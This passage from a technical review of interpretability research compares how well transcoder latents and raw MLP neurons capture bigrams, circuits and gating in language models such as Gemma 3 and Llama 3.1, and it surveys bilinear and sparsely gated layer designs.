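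The transcoders detected bigrams, pairs of neighbouring words such as "public health", better than the neurons did. The test used 1,500 common pairs, and the negative examples contained only one of the two words. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the average AUC was 0.891 for a single neuron and 0.988 for a single transcoder latent.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked up the text on which each chosen unit fired most strongly, because a high score doesn't show that a unit is specific to a bigram. For Gemma 3 4B, that text contained the target bigram for 75.6% of the latents and 0.0% of the neurons. For Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 21.7% and 0.6%.

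A linear probe on eight of the neurons reached an AUC of 0.991, so the neurons did carry the information. Someone who inspects neurons one at a time would miss it, because no single neuron is devoted to the pair. The transcoder's success also depends on how it was built. An ordinary top-k transcoder for Qwen had about the same AUC as the one that scored 21.7%, but its latents matched the bigram only 2.6% of the time.

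In one case, the researchers traced how a latent combined several neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 responded. The first also responded to "transparent", the second to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted". One of their transcoders had two latents that fired strongly only on "red". A weighted sum of four neurons' output directions had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with one latent's decoder, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron.

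It is unclear whether the model itself uses such combinations. In Llama 3.1 8B, earlier work traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer, and removing them lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. A transcoder for that layer had 87 latents that wrote to the same small subspace, and removing them all lowered accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that closely matched neurons lowered it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. The 24 may carry a partial second copy of the information, because removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy by 45 points more than removing the 63 alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski, however, regard the 24 as training artefacts.

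All 13 transcoders approximate dense models. Dictionaries may recover less of the gated structure in mixture-of-experts models. In a trial on one such model, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, only a quarter of the 131,584 neurons in one layer had a matching latent.

### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small set of units that together produce some behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits made of neurons must be larger than circuits made of SAE latents. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement. For example, the model should continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have", not "has".

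One test of a circuit replaced the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's average and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. A second test averaged out only the units in the circuit to see whether the preference disappeared. A circuit of about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, which made the neuron circuits about as small as the best SAE circuits.

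Two choices explain the difference from earlier comparisons. The first was to treat the MLP's hidden units as neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, and circuits built from those had to be about 100 times larger, probably because the down-projection mixes the hidden units. The second was to use a better attribution method, meaning a better way to score how much each unit contributed to an output.

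The neurons could also be interpretable. When a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 that fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states, but changing the group for the general idea of a state didn't change its top answer.

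These tasks are simple, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found a smaller advantage on ordinary text. At practical circuit sizes, graphs built from neurons explained more of the model's output than graphs from top-k transcoders, but less than graphs from Gemma Scope transcoders.

### Attribution with the gates held fixed

The attribution method that Arora and colleagues used, called RelP, makes the model easier to analyse by treating some of its terms as constants. For each input, it freezes the attention weights, the denominator in RMSNorm and the sigmoid inside SiLU. A SwiGLU neuron then becomes

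a = s · g · u, with s = sigmoid(g) held at its current value

With g = 3 and u = 2, s is 0.953 and the activation is 5.72. The method splits the credit for a product equally, so each branch gets 2.86 and passes it back to the earlier units that contributed to g or u. The credit always adds up to the activation.

Freezing s means that nothing gets credit for opening the gate. Suppose an earlier unit contributes 5 to g, which would be −2 without it. Removing that unit would lower the soft gate from 0.95 to 0.12 and make the neuron's activation −0.48, but the frozen formula keeps the gate at 0.95 and predicts −3.81. In a ReLU unit, the same treatment would freeze the entire gate, leaving the affine map for the current gating pattern.

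Other methods also take the gating pattern as given. A transcoder's Jacobian, for example, includes only the latents that are active on the current input. In *TensorLens*, Atad et al. (2026) go further and write a whole transformer as one linear operator that depends on the input. Such descriptions can be exact for a given input, as the path decomposition of a ReLU network is. They show how signals pass through the open gates, but they don't explain what produced the gating pattern.

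The circuits don't depend on this simplification, because Arora and colleagues ran their final tests on the original model, where the gates could change. But a list of influential neurons doesn't show why each one was on. A researcher could partly explain this by treating the gate pre-activation g as an output and tracing what produced it. Since g is a linear function of the layer's normalised input, each earlier component's contribution to it is easy to calculate.

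### Structure in the data or computation in the model

The difference between neuron features and other latents illustrates a more general worry about dictionaries. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue that methods fitted to activations tend to find features of the activations instead of features of the model. Activations inherit patterns from the data that the model may not use. For instance, if a model's two inputs always lie on a curve, an SAE may learn segments of the curve even though the model treats the inputs as unrelated.

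In another of their examples, a layer represents red and blue squares and circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents would learn one for each combination, such as "red square", because then only one latent is active at a time. The layer's activations don't show whether the model uses the combinations or the two separate properties.

In their last example, ten ReLU units whose gates open at different points can together approximate x². The next layer uses only one direction in the units' ten-dimensional activation space, the weighted sum that gives x². Nothing would push an SAE trained on the ten activations to find that direction. It would probably find several others, which reflect where the gates open and might look meaningful to someone reading examples.

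Readers of the essay replied that researchers can change a feature inside the model and check whether the output changes as expected, which would expose patterns that the model doesn't use. They also argued that a dictionary can be useful even if it divides things up differently from the model, since we can still identify red from "red square" and "red circle" together. Chughtai and Bushnaq answer that the raw neurons also contain all the information, and that a decomposition is meant to find the parts the model uses. They argue that if finding those parts requires knowledge of later computations, activations alone aren't enough, but they agree that their argument isn't conclusive.

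They also accept that transcoders solve only part of the problem. If an MLP rotates a curve in the data, a transcoder can still divide the curve into segments and learn one latent for each, even though the model makes no such division. This argument would predict the poor Jacobian match of non-neuron latents. The main finding of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), stated in its title, also supports the argument. A random transformer has learned nothing, so an interpretable latent in one must reflect the data or the architecture.

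In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used a model's weights to predict which tokens an SAE latent should make more likely, then removed the latent and measured the change. In 88 to 100% of pairs, removing a latent with a clear predicted token changed that token's score more than removing a similar-sized latent without one. The weights can therefore predict the effects of at least some SAE latents. But only about a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2 models passed the test for a clear set of tokens, and the study didn't examine how latents affect the gates of the next MLP.

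### Layers that remove the gates or make them explicit

Some researchers have changed the architecture instead, so that no dictionary has to approximate a hidden gate. A bilinear layer is a GLU without the activation function:

a = (w·x)(v·x)

Sharkey proposed such layers for interpretability in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023). Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how to analyse them. For any output direction, the whole layer computes xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix built from the weights. It has eigenvalues λᵢ and perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ, so

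xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ·x)²

This is exact for every input and needs no training text. For a single neuron whose two weight vectors have equal length, the formula gives

a = ¼((w + v)·x)² − ¼((w − v)·x)²

The two eigenvectors point along the sum and difference of the weights. The effective encoders that hold approximately for a SwiGLU neuron at strong activations are therefore exact for a bilinear neuron.

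Pearce and colleagues used this method in a small language model to trace how a feature for "not good" arises. The feature needs both a negation such as "not" and a word with negative sentiment, a combination that a linear readout of the layer's input can only approximate. Two eigenvectors predicted the feature's strength with a correlation of 0.66. But the researchers took the feature from an SAE, because in a deep model they still had to find meaningful output directions. They also note that eigenvectors may mix several meanings.

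Bilinear layers seem to perform only slightly worse. In experiments by Pearce and colleagues, they reached the same loss as SwiGLU layers after equal training time, and a marginally worse loss with equal data. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, 500-million-parameter models with bilinear layers and modified attention needed about 4% more data to match the standard design, though the paper's estimate ranges from 15% worse to 10% better. According to *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), replacing an ordinary MLP with a bilinear one of the same width adds 33% to a model's parameters, or 8% if the layer is a quarter narrower. The increase comes from a third weight matrix, which SwiGLU layers already have.

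Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, takes the opposite approach and puts all the nonlinearity into an explicit gate. A small gating network scores a large pool of neurons, keeps the eight with the highest scores in each of several parallel channels, and adds up their outputs:

output = Σᵢ gᵢ (w_in,i · x) w_out,i

Here gᵢ is the neuron's gating weight, which is zero for every unselected neuron. The neurons have no activation function, so the layer is linear when the gating weights are fixed. To reduce computation, each neuron corresponds to a pair of entries, one from each of two lists, so the network can select from a million neurons by computing only 2,000 scores.

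In models trained with equal amounts of computation, this layer matched or beat ordinary MLPs, SwiGLU layers and two mixture-of-experts designs. Adding an activation function made it worse, raising test perplexity at the largest compute budget from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1. The layer's main drawback is memory use, since the model must store many parameters that it seldom uses. The largest budget was only 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, far less than it takes to train current commercial models, so the advantage might not last at scale.

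Schug then used the gating weights to describe what the layer was doing. In a four-layer model trained on children's stories, tokens with similar gating weights often had similar roles. Characters' names clustered near the pronouns, and the gating weights for "dog" resembled those for other animals. Gating weights contain magnitudes as well as on/off states, so this doesn't show how much information the choice of active neurons carries on its own. Repeating the comparison with the layer's input vectors would test whether the gating weights reveal similarities that the input vectors don't.
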